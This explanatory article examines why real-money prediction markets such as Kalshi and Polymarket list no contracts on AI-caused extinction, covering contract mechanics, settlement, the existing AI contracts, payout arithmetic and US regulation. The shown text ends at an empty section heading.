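# Why real-money exchanges list no markets on AI-caused extinction

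## How event contracts work and which AI contracts are listed

On a prediction market, people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two dominant exchanges, offer contracts on elections, wars, interest rates, sport and whether the US president will say a particular word in a given month. They also offer contracts on AI, such as which company will have the top-ranked model or when a company will announce that it has built a human-level system. Neither exchange appears to offer a contract on whether AI will cause human extinction, a possibility that some leading AI researchers take seriously.

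People usually give one of three reasons why real-money exchanges list no markets on AI-caused extinction: nobody could collect the winnings, US law prevents such markets, or the exchanges fear for their reputation and revenue. Judging between these reasons requires knowing how the contracts work, who decides which ones to list, and what the exchanges already offer on AI.

Betting on public events is much older than prediction-market websites. Fortune reports that an earlier American wave peaked with the 1916 presidential election. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which now regulates US prediction markets along with futures and other derivatives, licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. The CFTC's June 2026 rule proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, puts trading on the prediction markets the agency licenses at more than $25 billion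 in 2025. The futures markets it oversees had a notional value of around $31 trillion.

### A worked trade

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether Congress will pass a certain AI law by 31 December. The contract has a YES share and a NO share, which together always pay $1.

Suppose one trader thinks the law has a fair chance of passing and offers 30 cents for a YES share. If the exchange finds someone willing to pay 70 cents for a NO share, it collects both payments and issues each trader a share. If the law passes, the YES holder receives $1, for a profit of 70 cents, and the NO holder loses 70 cents. If the law hasn't passed by the deadline, the NO holder receives the $1, for a profit of 30 cents. The exchange earns fees and has no stake in the result, whereas customers at a casino or conventional betting site bet against the house.

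Either trader can sell before the deadline. If a committee approves the bill in October and the price of a YES share rises to 45 cents, the first trader can sell for a profit of 15 cents. The buyer then holds the claim to the dollar.

The price of a share also serves as a forecast. If the event has probability *q*, a YES share pays *q* dollars on average, so buying it at price *p* brings an average profit of *q* − *p*. A trader who puts the chance of the law at 40% expects 40 cents from a YES share that costs 30, and so has reason to buy it. Someone who puts the chance at 20% expects 80 cents from a NO share that costs 70, and has reason to buy that. Purchases of YES shares push the YES price up and purchases of NO shares push it down, until the money on the two sides balances. Traders and journalists therefore read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. The CFTC accepts this reading in its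 proposal, and contrasts these prices with the odds in legal sports gambling, which the betting company typically sets and adjusts itself.

A contract's price gives only an approximate probability. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a set of contracts on the value of the AI company Anthropic at its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. In early November 2026, a YES share in the range from $1.50 trillion to $1.75 trillion cost 68.3 cents and a NO share cost 37.3 cents, a total of $1.056 for a pair that pays exactly $1. The NO price implies that somebody stood ready to pay 62.7 cents for a YES share. The midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3 is 65.5, the percentage at the top of the listing, but Polymarket's explanation further down the page used the purchase price and gave the chance as 68%. A long analysis of both exchanges in the magazine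 Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the midpoint, which is the usual convention. A gap of five or six cents matters little for an event with a chance near two in three, but a great deal for one with a chance of one or two in a hundred.

### Full collateral

In the worked trade, the buyer and seller together deposited the whole dollar payout on the day they traded. This is called full collateral, and it means no one trades on credit. In ordinary futures, such as wheat, a trader deposits only a fraction of the contract's value and must add money when the price moves the wrong way, so a large enough move can leave the trader owing more than they have.

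Full collateral removes that danger because no trader can lose more than the original deposit, and the winner does not depend on the loser's ability to pay. On 23 November, the CFTC announced a rule that creates an alternative data-reporting framework for certain "fully collateralized event contracts" (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The framework begins on 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

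The drawback is that traders' money is tied up while they hold the contract. Someone who buys a NO share at 98 cents on a contract that ends in four years will earn 2 cents if the event doesn't happen, or about half a percent a year, unless the exchange pays interest on the deposit. Few people want to lock up savings for that return. The problem is worst for traders who think an unlikely event is even less likely than the price implies, since they must put up nearly the whole dollar to win a few cents. It also gets worse the longer the contract runs, which gives exchanges a practical reason to prefer events that will be over soon.

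### Who decides what to list

A regulated exchange is one that the CFTC has licensed as a "designated contract market". It can list a new contract without prior approval by filing a declaration that the contract complies with the law, a process called self-certification.

Kalshi's 2024 filing on an exchange rule shows the form such a declaration takes, though it didn't cover a contract. The rule concerned position levels for market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices continuously. Kalshi explained the rule, reported that no one had expressed opposing views, certified that the rule complied with the Commodity Exchange Act and posted a copy on its website. Its head of markets signed the filing.

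For contracts, the exchange also attests to a legitimate economic purpose, such as hedging a risk or discovering a price. The technology writer Molly White doubts that this means much in practice. Her article *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there* lists some of the contracts that Kalshi had put through the procedure, including one on who would be a bridesmaid at Taylor Swift's wedding and one on whether a YouTuber would cut his hair during a broadcast. Neither has an obvious use to a business as a hedge.

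Under the Act's Special Rule, the CFTC can still bar contracts that involve certain activities, including war and terrorism, if it finds the contracts contrary to the public interest. The agency approved a final rule on this power on 4 December 2026, as reported in Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

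Offshore platforms are prediction markets that operate without CFTC licenses and often settle in cryptocurrency. They don't file declarations with the agency, and their managers can list whatever contracts they like, subject to any other laws that apply to them.

On both kinds of exchange, the company chooses which contracts to list. Users can propose ideas, but as Asterisk notes, only the play-money site Manifold lets them create their own markets. According to a January 2026 count in *Mantic Monday*, the regular forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Kalshi settles close to five thousand contracts a month and Polymarket about a thousand, so either could easily add one more. If a subject of wide public interest is missing, the company probably decided against it or never saw a workable way to write the contract.

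### Settlement

Settlement means deciding whether the event happened and paying the winning side. Each contract has written criteria, and most name a source: a government statistic, a company announcement, a public ranking or a consensus of news reports. The exchanges differ in who applies the criteria.

At Kalshi, a member of staff decides how a contract settles. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how literally the staff can take the wording. Kalshi had a contract on the size of the Oscars' television audience, which would settle when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number minutes after the ceremony, without warning that it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number, so traders who had bet on the correct figure lost.

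Polymarket's international site settles disputed markets by a vote among owners of a cryptocurrency token, UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it. If there is a dispute, UMA owners stake their tokens and vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to those on the winning side, so each voter tries to vote with the majority. The true answer is normally the easiest one for thousands of strangers to converge on. Owners also have a longer-term interest in honest votes, because the token loses value if people stop trusting the system.

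The voting system works most of the time. The column describes one outright breakdown, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Holders of YES shares called for a vote when Polymarket's employees were away and few token owners were paying attention. Two minutes before voting ended, an employee recommended NO, then saw that it was too late to change the result and switched the recommendation to YES. The final count was 99% for YES. The column treats its other cases as honest disputes over ambiguous words, including one over whether a jacket that President Zelensky wore counted as a suit. Traders had put more than $100 million on that question.

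Naming a clear source does not guarantee a correct payout either. One Polymarket contract on the capture of the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map changed to show, falsely, that Russia held the town, and Polymarket paid the YES side. The institute later said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member.

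Strictly speaking, an event contract pays according to what a source reports and how an employee or a body of voters interprets it. Both methods need people after the event to publish the source and apply it to the contract. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to do this.

### The legal position of Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi has been a regulated exchange since it opened in 2021. Its main conflict with the CFTC was over elections. In 2023 the agency ordered it to stop offering contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, won in a district court in 2024 and relisted the contracts. The agency dropped its appeal after the change of administration in 2025. Kalshi's transaction volume in 2025 was around 1,680% higher than in 2024, according to The Ringer (2026), and CNN and CNBC signed agreements to use its data in their coverage.

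It is legally unsettled whether states can regulate Kalshi too. Several states regard much of its business as unlicensed gambling, and White describes a suit that Massachusetts filed in September 2025. The CFTC sides with Kalshi, arguing in its 2026 proposal that Congress gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over trading on the exchanges it licenses. It cites an opinion from the same year by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a case that Kalshi brought. CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* reported in August 2026 on the city's inquiry into allegations of deceptive marketing and of targeting young adults.

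Polymarket began in 2020 as a US company that took bets in cryptocurrency and certified none of its contracts to the CFTC. In 2022 the agency fined it $1.4 million and ordered it to stop offering unregistered contracts to Americans. For the next few years it operated offshore, asking users to declare that they were outside the United States and blocking American internet addresses. White says users regularly got around this barrier. Polymarket then bought an exchange that already had a CFTC licence, and the agency issued a no-action letter, which states that staff will not recommend enforcement over a given matter. This cleared the way for Polymarket to return to the US.

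Polymarket therefore runs two venues. The international site, polymarket.com, is still an offshore platform, while the American site, polymarket.us, is subject to US listing rules. In November 2026, a banner at the top of the international site directed anyone who wanted to trade from the United States to polymarket.us. The international site's contract on Anthropic's IPO, for example, appeared below this banner.

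This split helps explain the missing contracts. If US law alone kept a subject off the exchanges, it would probably still appear on Polymarket's international site, which has long carried contracts on wars that American exchanges avoided.

### Contracts on AI

AI is a small part of the business. Asterisk examined about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts from January 2024 to early March 2026. It set aside the categories that could never be useful, which left 13,500 contracts, then sorted those by the kind of value they might offer and found 6,797 that could be useful to somebody. These included "some dozens" on AI, with $25 million in trading on which laboratory would have the top model on certain dates. Interest has risen since. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*, an article in the technology publication The Information, reports that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached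 nearly $10 million, and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

The main AI contracts are on model rankings. Kalshi's weekly "Best AIs this week?" contracts settle on Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Polymarket has a monthly version. Its traders gave Google a 70% chance for October 2026, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Polymarket also has a longer contract, *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, which pays on any listed company that reaches the highest Arena rank before the end of 2026. The prices add up to well over 100% because more than one company can do so.

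A Kalshi contract on AI coding ability is carefully worded. According to another Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), it pays on the company whose model leads the "Coding Average" column of the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Later corrections to the table do not count. Kalshi offers shares in nine named companies, and none of these shares pay if another company comes first. In August traders were bidding close to 60 cents for Anthropic. A panel of eight forecasters gave Anthropic a 35.0% chance and OpenAI 36.7%, and gave 9.5% to a company that Kalshi had not listed.

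Both exchanges also have contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Experts disagree about what would count as AGI, so the exchanges tie the payout to an announcement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a cryptocurrency wallet through which people can trade Kalshi's contract, gives its terms. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained AGI, and the source of verification is OpenAI itself. It would therefore pay out on a premature claim but not on an AGI that OpenAI kept secret. Polymarket's equivalent has the same weakness. It stood at 16% in late April 2026, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a page of trading data, and at 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

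On law and government, Polymarket has offered a contract on whether an "AI data center moratorium" would pass before 2027. It stood at 96.9% in April, which means traders thought the outcome nearly certain. Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* sets out the terms of another contract, which pays if a US federal or state authority formally charges an AI system. Charges against the company behind the system don't count. The primary source for resolving the contract is official information from the US government.

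Of the contracts described here, the closest to one on an AI disaster is about share prices. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* had attracted $2.93 million by August 2026. It pays if at least three events on a list happen within 90 days. The list includes a 50% fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares from their all-time high and a 40% fall in a fund that tracks semiconductor companies. The price was 12% in August and 6% on 10 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took the 6% price to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds" through December. That goes too far, because a NO share also pays if Nvidia loses 45% and the semiconductor fund 35%, which few investors would describe as holding.

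| Contract | Exchange | What settles it | End date | Price of YES | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top coding model on LiveBench | Kalshi | LiveBench's "Coding Average" | 31 Dec 2026 | Anthropic, near 60¢ (Aug 2026) | – | 商傳媒 |
| Companies with a #1 AI model by 31 December | Polymarket | Arena rank | 31 Dec 2026 | Google 77¢, OpenAI 41¢ (May 2026) | $14,200 | Polymarket |
| OpenAI achieves AGI | Kalshi | Announcement by OpenAI | 31 Dec 2029 (latest of three dates) | 44¢ | – | Solflare |
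| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | Consensus of reporting, through UMA | 31 Dec 2026 | 12¢ (June 2026) | $78,000 | ClearMarket |
| Anthropic's IPO valuation | Polymarket | Valuation at the IPO | 31 Dec 2027 | $1.50–1.75 trillion, 65.5¢ (Nov 2026) | $319,365 | Polymarket |
| AI data center moratorium passed | Polymarket | Passage of a moratorium | 31 Dec 2026 | 96.9¢ (Apr 2026) | $25,100 | Struct |
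| AI bubble bursts | Polymarket | Share prices and other market events | 31 Dec 2026 | 12¢ (Aug 2026) | $2.93 million | Polymarket |

Most of these contracts end within a year or so of opening, and some within a week. The exception is Kalshi's AGI contract, which runs to the end of 2029, though Kalshi also offers earlier dates. Short terms suit traders with deposits tied up, but they make the contracts less useful to anyone trying to learn from them. Asterisk judged the AI contracts too poor to help a firm choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation, partly because a week is too short a period and AI experts do not consider Arena's voting a credible measure.

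Nearly all of these contracts also settle on something an outsider can look up, such as a league table, a company statement, an official document or a closing price. This is how the exchanges make a vague subject tradable. There is no agreed answer to whether AI has become as capable as a person, so an exchange can ask instead whether OpenAI has announced it, which will be known by midnight on the contract's last day.

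Whichever side wins one of these contracts, the winners can spend the money. The bubble contract pays in a bad year for investors, but the stock exchange must still be open to produce the closing prices. The contract on criminal charges requires a working prosecutor's office. Even the AGI contract, which concerns the event that many people worried about extinction fear most, pays on a press release, so OpenAI must still be operating and people must be around to read it.

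### Looking for an extinction contract

As of early December 2026, a search of Kalshi, Polymarket, and third-party sites that republish their listings found no contracts on extinction, a stated number of deaths caused by AI, or a physical disaster caused by AI. None turned up on smaller real-money venues either, though the evidence there is thinner.

It is safer to conclude that no extinction contract is on offer now than that nobody ever offered one. The exchanges open and close thousands of contracts a month, and a small one could come and go without anyone writing about it. They can also remove the traces. The public policy scholar Don Moynihan recounts in *The (Poly)Market Nobody Knows How to Govern* that Polymarket opened a contract on a nuclear detonation, took nearly $1 million in bets and then archived it, so that no record remained on the site.

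The exchanges have no general rule against contracts on bad events. The Ringer mentions one on whether a 10-kiloton meteor will strike the Earth before 2030. Asterisk counted 2,821 contracts that help people monitor risks, with $3.8 billion in trading. Its examples include a Pakistani strike on India, a US bank failure and 10,000 cases of measles in the United States. Contracts on geopolitical danger were the largest group. The same analysis, however, classed AI contracts as a source of new information about technology.

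In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten listed questions that are central to important disagreements and that Kalshi and Polymarket might be failing to cover. "Will AI be misaligned?", meaning will it pursue aims its makers did not intend, was near the top, along with whether larger models will lead all the way to AGI. The column argued that such questions are missing because they are often far off, conditional on something else or hard to settle, and exchanges have little reason to solve those problems while sports betting pays so well.

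Play-money markets, where traders can't exchange the currency for cash, do host questions about AI catastrophe, including extinction. Manifold users, for instance, have traded on *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, where "never" stood at 22%.

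## The view that an extinction contract cannot work because no one can be paid

The simplest explanation for the missing contracts is that nobody could spend the winnings. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "a pretty obvious conclusion" and says it is probably a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi don't ask whether humanity will go extinct by a given date. The post argues that everyone could buy NO shares because, if they were wrong, nobody would be around to tell them so.

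A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what anyone could pay after an AI catastrophe that would be as good as $50 today. Someone replying on behalf of Metaculus, a forecasting site, said that it has no betting. Its forecasters earn scores and medals, and the site encourages them to give their true beliefs even where the prospect of extinction distorts their incentives. An exchange that pays in dollars can't rely on such encouragement. Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket appears to have publicly given the payment problem as its own reason for not listing extinction markets.

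### What a YES share is worth

In the earlier example of a contract on an AI law, a trader who thought the law had a 40% chance of passing valued a YES share at 40 cents. That valuation assumes a dollar is equally useful whether or not the law passes. Without that assumption, the trader values the share by multiplying three numbers for each possible outcome and adding up the results. The three numbers are the outcome's probability, the share's payout, and the usefulness of a dollar in that outcome, on a scale where an ordinary dollar counts as 1.

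For the AI law, usefulness is 1 either way and the answer is still 40 cents. For an extinction contract, let *q* be the probability of extinction by the deadline. A dollar has a usefulness of 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't, so:

- value of a YES share = (1 − *q*) × $0 × 1 + *q* × $1 × 0 = $0
- value of a NO share = (1 − *q*) × $1 × 1 + *q* × $0 × 0 = $(1 − *q*)

The YES share is worth nothing whether *q* is 1% or 90%. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has no more reason to buy it than someone who finds the idea absurd.

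The LessWrong post reaches the same result with a die game. In the game, a contract pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, but returns the stake if it shows 1. The chance of winning is 50%, yet the fair price is 60 cents, because a 1 cancels the bet and three of the other five faces win. Extinction corresponds to rolling a 1, so a trader's fair price for any event is its probability assuming humanity survives. For extinction, that probability is zero.

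The post concedes that the contract shouldn't be thought of as offering a refund, since dead traders don't get their stakes back. But traders have to keep their money somewhere, and extinction would make the alternatives worthless too. It is therefore better to compare the contract with a government bond, which also shows what the other side of the trade would charge.

### What a seller would charge

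Someone who sells a YES share at 5 cents is in effect buying a NO share for 95 cents. The exchange holds the 95 cents until the deadline, so selling YES on an extinction contract is not free money, even though the seller can lose only if humanity goes extinct, when the loss would no longer matter.

Suppose the contract runs for four years, a bond pays 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest on deposits. A trader who sells 1,000 YES shares at 5 cents deposits $950 and collects $1,000 if humanity survives. The same $950 in bonds would grow to about $1,111. At 4% a year, 85.5 cents (1/1.04⁴) grows to $1 in four years, so the trader has to sell YES for at least 14.5 cents to match the bond.

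The seller's opinion of AI doesn't affect this figure. If the seller thinks extinction is 50% likely, the NO share has only a 50% chance of bringing usable money, but so does the bond. Someone who fears extinction might spend the money now instead of saving it, but the fear is no reason to prefer one investment to the other.

Pricing works differently for a contract on an event that leaves ordinary life intact, such as the passage of a law. The table shows the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept for a YES share in each contract, under the same assumptions and if both traders agree on the probability.

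| Probability of the event | Buyer's limit, ordinary event | Seller's limit, ordinary event | Buyer's limit, extinction | Seller's limit, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9¢ | 15.4¢ | 0¢ | 14.5¢ |
| 10% | 8.5¢ | 23.1¢ | 0¢ | 14.5¢ |
| 50% | 42.7¢ | 57.3¢ | 0¢ | 14.5¢ |

Locking up money for four years also hurts the ordinary contract. The buyer's and seller's limits are always 14.5 cents apart, so two traders would have to disagree by about 17 percentage points before a trade suited both. But an outsider could still learn something about traders' beliefs from the price, because both limits rise with the probability, whereas the limits on the extinction contract stay the same whatever the probability is.

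Anyone who took the midpoint between a bid of zero and an offer of 14.5 cents would report a 7% chance of extinction, but that figure would depend on the interest rate and the length of the contract. Even if every trader thought extinction impossible, the lowest price a seller would accept would be 3.8 cents on a one-year contract and 32.4 cents on a ten-year one.

### Interest on deposits

These figures change if the exchange pays interest. Kalshi first paid 4.05%, and its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, said customers no longer had to choose between earning interest at a bank and making a trade. In early December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on cash, open positions and the collateral behind them. It calculates interest daily on the value of a customer's portfolio at the last traded prices. The rate can change at any time, and only customers in the United States with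 an average monthly balance of at least $250 qualify.

A seller who earns 3.5% on Kalshi instead of 4% on a bond gives up half a percentage point a year. Over four years, this lowers the break-even price of a YES share from 14.5 cents to about 2 cents. If Kalshi matched the bond rate, the break-even price would be zero. In each case, the seller would charge the same amount whatever they thought of AI, and the buyer would offer nothing. Paying 3.5% interest would therefore lower the apparent chance of extinction from 14.5% to about 2% without anyone changing their mind about the risk.

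Polymarket pays a "holding reward" of 4.00% a year, but only on a list of 13 markets. They cover the 2028 presidential election, control of Congress after the 2026 midterms, whether leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping will leave office, and a ceasefire in Ukraine. The reward comes out of Polymarket's own treasury, and the company can change the rate or cap the total. Holders of a new extinction contract would earn no reward unless Polymarket added it to the list, so the 14.5-cent figure still applies on Polymarket.

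Some evidence suggests that unpaid interest distorts real prices. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, by the founder of a company that makes trading tools, compares contracts on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl. The price was 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket, where the contract earned no interest. The article argues that Kalshi's price is more trustworthy and that nobody could profit by correcting Polymarket's, because traders would lose more in interest over nine months than they would gain from the correction. Polymarket's Seahawks market was also thin. A $30,000 order would have exhausted one side of it, whereas it took about $600,000 to move the price by a tenth of a percentage point in Polymarket's interest-paying contract on JD Vance winning the presidency.

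Quantcha's *What Kalshi’s Margin Filing Means for Options Premium Sellers*, by the same writer, contains evidence against the theory. If the cost of tying up money set the gap between buying and selling prices, the gap should widen as contracts get longer. On heavy favourites, it was no wider at two years than at two months. But the article covers Kalshi, where deposits earn interest, so the extra cost of a longer contract should be only a cent or so.

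### The contract on the return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket already has a contract that almost everyone expects to resolve to NO. It pays YES holders if the Second Coming occurs by 31 December 2026, as judged by "a consensus of credible sources" (Accrue, *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*). Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, puts its trading volume in December at over $70 million and says YES cost between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year. The 2025 version attracted $3.3 million, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

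The contract's trading volume is a poor measure of how many people believe the event will happen. In February, a user accidentally put up $70,000 in rewards for anyone who kept buy and sell orders open on the contract. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026) report in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* that traders seeking a share of the rewards produced more than $29 million of volume in 24 hours. That was roughly two fifths of all trading in the contract up to December.

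The price stays above zero because betting NO ties up money for a small return. Eric Neyman's post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* looked at the 2025 contract three days after it opened, when YES cost 3 cents. Neyman calculated that other traders could win over $13,000 by betting NO until the price fell to 1 cent, but they would have had to leave more than $1 million on Polymarket until the end of the year, for a return of about 1%. Parry compares the return for 2026 with that of a US Treasury bill, which pays about 4% a year at much less risk than a cryptocurrency betting site.

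The actual price has often been lower than this reasoning predicts. At 4% interest, a one-year contract that is certain to end in NO should have a YES price of about 3.8 cents. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the price stayed around 2.5 cents in early 2026. At that price, many holders of NO shares were accepting less than they could have earned on a Treasury bill. Some of them probably already had cryptocurrency on the site, and moving money in or out takes effort and often several days. Offers on a four-year extinction contract might likewise be below 14.5 cents.

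The motives of YES buyers are harder to explain. Neyman doubted three possible motives: sincere belief, hope that Polymarket would pay out by mistake, and the fun of telling people about the bet. Neyman argued that sincere believers seldom bet on prediction markets, that Polymarket would overrule a false result to protect its reputation, and that several people had spent hundreds of dollars, which is a lot to spend on a joke. Some commenters replied that plenty of people would spend that much for fun. Another pointed out that at very low prices Polymarket's rewards go only to traders with orders on both sides, which gives them a reason to bid for YES without believing in it. Blaze Media's *No one knows the day or hour of Jesus’ return* (2026) mentions a trader who had lost $58,000 on the YES side by November.

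### Buying to resell

Neyman preferred an explanation from a friend who trades on Polymarket. In this explanation, the YES buyers expect people on the NO side to want their money back before the end of the year and to pay to get it, so they can buy YES without expecting to collect the dollar.

The comments under Neyman's post give an example. One trader buys a YES share in the Jesus contract for 3 cents, and another buys the NO share for 97 cents. In November, the second trader wants to buy a share in a New York mayoral candidate that costs 70 cents and that the trader thinks is worth 85. To free up money, the trader sells the NO share for 95 cents, a loss of 2 cents. The first trader can now sell the YES share for 5 cents, a profit of 2 cents. Polymarket converts a YES share and a NO share back into $1 as soon as one person holds both, so a YES share is useful to anyone stuck with a NO share,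 even if both traders know the YES share will never pay.

Traders have profited before by selling shares in an unlikely outcome before the market resolved. A week before the 2024 US election, YES shares in Kamala Harris winning safely Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. By election day they cost about 1.5 cents, because holders of NO shares needed cash to place other bets. According to Neyman, anyone who bought in October and sold on election day got five times what they paid, although Harris's chances in Kentucky hadn't improved.

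Resale is a good reply to the claim that a YES share in an extinction contract is worthless. A frightening AI accident might attract new buyers, and an early buyer could sell to them and spend the proceeds. But each buyer needs a later buyer, and whoever holds the share on the last day gets nothing, whether or not the world ends.

The YES price also tends to fall as the deadline approaches, because the return on NO shares attracts buyers. Another of the post's readers calculated that a NO share bought for 97 cents with a month to go earns about 3% in that month, equivalent to 44% over a year. Anyone who buys YES to resell is therefore betting that demand for YES shares, or for cash, will rise soon enough. Demand could rise because of a scare about AI, but also because of a close election.

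The Jesus contract shows how misleading the resulting price can be. In February 2026 Polymarket ran a second contract on whether the price of the first would be above 5 cents for most of the hour after midnight on 17 February. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, Polymarket's own minute-by-minute price data settled the question. People who held YES shares in the second contract could therefore gain by pushing up the price in the first. Edelstein reports that the price in the first rose from around 2.5 cents to a peak of 4.7 cents on 10 February, and Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* attributes the jump to this incentive. The price never reached 5 cents, and the second contract ended at zero after more than $665,000 of trading.

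Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, wrote at the time that the price movements came from traders "trying to out-think each other" and had nothing to do with collecting information, since most traders knew the chance of a second coming that year was zero. Polymarket nevertheless advertised the rise on social media. A similar jump in an extinction contract would be much easier to mistake for news, because people disagree about the risk.

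### Paying out before the end

Another reply is that a contract could settle on an early sign of disaster, while there is still time to spend the money. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a short post from the same circle of writers, suggests trading on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or the rate of biotechnology accidents. These events are survivable and happen more than once, so traders can learn from experience whether they have been too pessimistic or too optimistic.

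For AI, the equivalent would be a survivable-disaster contract, which pays if AI causes a stated large harm that leaves people, courts and money in place. Winners could be paid, but the price would reflect the chance of that disaster rather than the chance of extinction. If the contract traded at 5 cents, someone would still have to estimate, without a market price, how often a disaster of that kind leads to extinction.

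Extinction might also be slow. The post gives the example of a nuclear winter, in which one failure leads to another and people die over a long period. Winners would then have some use for their money. Suppose a dollar would be a fifth as useful as it is now. If the chance of extinction is 10%, a YES share is worth 10% × $1 × 0.2, or 2 cents before interest. Buyers would bid something, and would bid more as they grew more worried. But an outsider who saw a price of 2 cents couldn't tell whether traders expected a 10% risk and a dollar a fifth as useful, or a 2% risk and a dollar that kept its full value.

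Dollars would also be more useful to some traders than to others. A reader of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* who lives in Australia said they were tempted by contracts on nuclear war. They expected the Australian government to keep functioning better than most, which would make winnings more valuable there than elsewhere. But nearly all such contracts pay in US dollars, which put the reader off.

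The economist Robin Hanson has suggested paying in tickets to a refuge from the disaster instead of in money. The more likely someone thinks a disaster is, the more they should pay for a ticket, which is most useful when money is least useful. This works for catastrophes that some people could survive in a shelter, but not for an AI that kills everyone, including those in the refuge.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* accepts that tickets and slow disasters partly solve the payment problem, but argues that there is a worse one. Traders who overestimate the risk lose a little money every year and eventually drop out. Those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then if nobody honours the tickets. The market would therefore tend to keep the optimists, whether or not they were right.

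Two people who trust each other can make a private bet in which the optimist pays the pessimist up front and the pessimist repays more later if the world survives. An exchange that takes full collateral from both sides can't offer this bet because it holds the money until the result is known.

### Nobody left to declare the result

Settlement is a separate problem. The full dollar would already be on deposit, but neither Kalshi's staff nor Polymarket's token voters would be alive to award it to the YES side.

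A programmer could get around this by having the contract pay the YES side unless a living person confirmed by a certain date that humanity had survived. After an extinction, the money would go to accounts whose owners were dead, so the change would not make the shares more valuable. It would also allow a software fault or a missed message to trigger the payment while everyone was alive.

Under the usual rules, nobody would ever see an extinction contract correctly settle as YES. This makes it much like Neyman's imaginary contract, "This Market Will Resolve No At The End Of 2025". Everyone knows how that contract will end, so its price depends only on how much traders want their cash before then. Parry wonders why Polymarket doesn't replace the Jesus contract with one of this kind, and guesses that the reason is marketing or a legal difficulty.

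A trader who held a YES share until the market resolved could collect a usable dollar only if it resolved YES by mistake. Such mistakes do happen. When Neyman argued in his post that Polymarket would overrule a false result on the Second Coming, readers brought up the mistaken result on the Ukrainian minerals deal. A false declaration of human extinction would be harder to sustain, since everyone who lost money on it would be alive to dispute it. Still, a fraction of a cent in the price might reflect doubts about Polymarket's voting system.

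None of these difficulties prevents an exchange from listing the contract. An exchange earns fees from people who trade, whatever their reasons, and it doesn't need the price to be informative. Polymarket has offered the Jesus contract two years running, even though almost nobody expects YES to win and, as one of Neyman's readers remarked, people would probably stop using money if it did. The payment problem is a good reason to distrust the price of an extinction contract, and for careful traders to avoid the YES side, but it doesn't explain why Polymarket lists a contract on the Second Coming and none on human extinction.

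## The view that US law keeps extinction contracts off exchanges

US law might stop an exchange from listing an extinction contract even if the payment problem doesn't. A provision called the Special Rule lets the CFTC bar event contracts involving war, terrorism and certain other activities, and an AI that killed everyone might do so through one of these. The CFTC's June 2026 proposal quotes Blanche Lincoln, the senator who wrote the provision. She told the Senate in 2010 that the aim was to prevent markets in which citizens could "profit from devastating events", a description that fits human extinction.

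The provision is narrower than this description suggests. Its list of activities does not include death or disaster, and the CFTC can force an exchange to remove a contract only after making a formal finding against it. Whether an AI extinction contract is legal therefore depends on how the exchange words it, how the CFTC interprets the list, and whether the agency decides to act.

### The Special Rule

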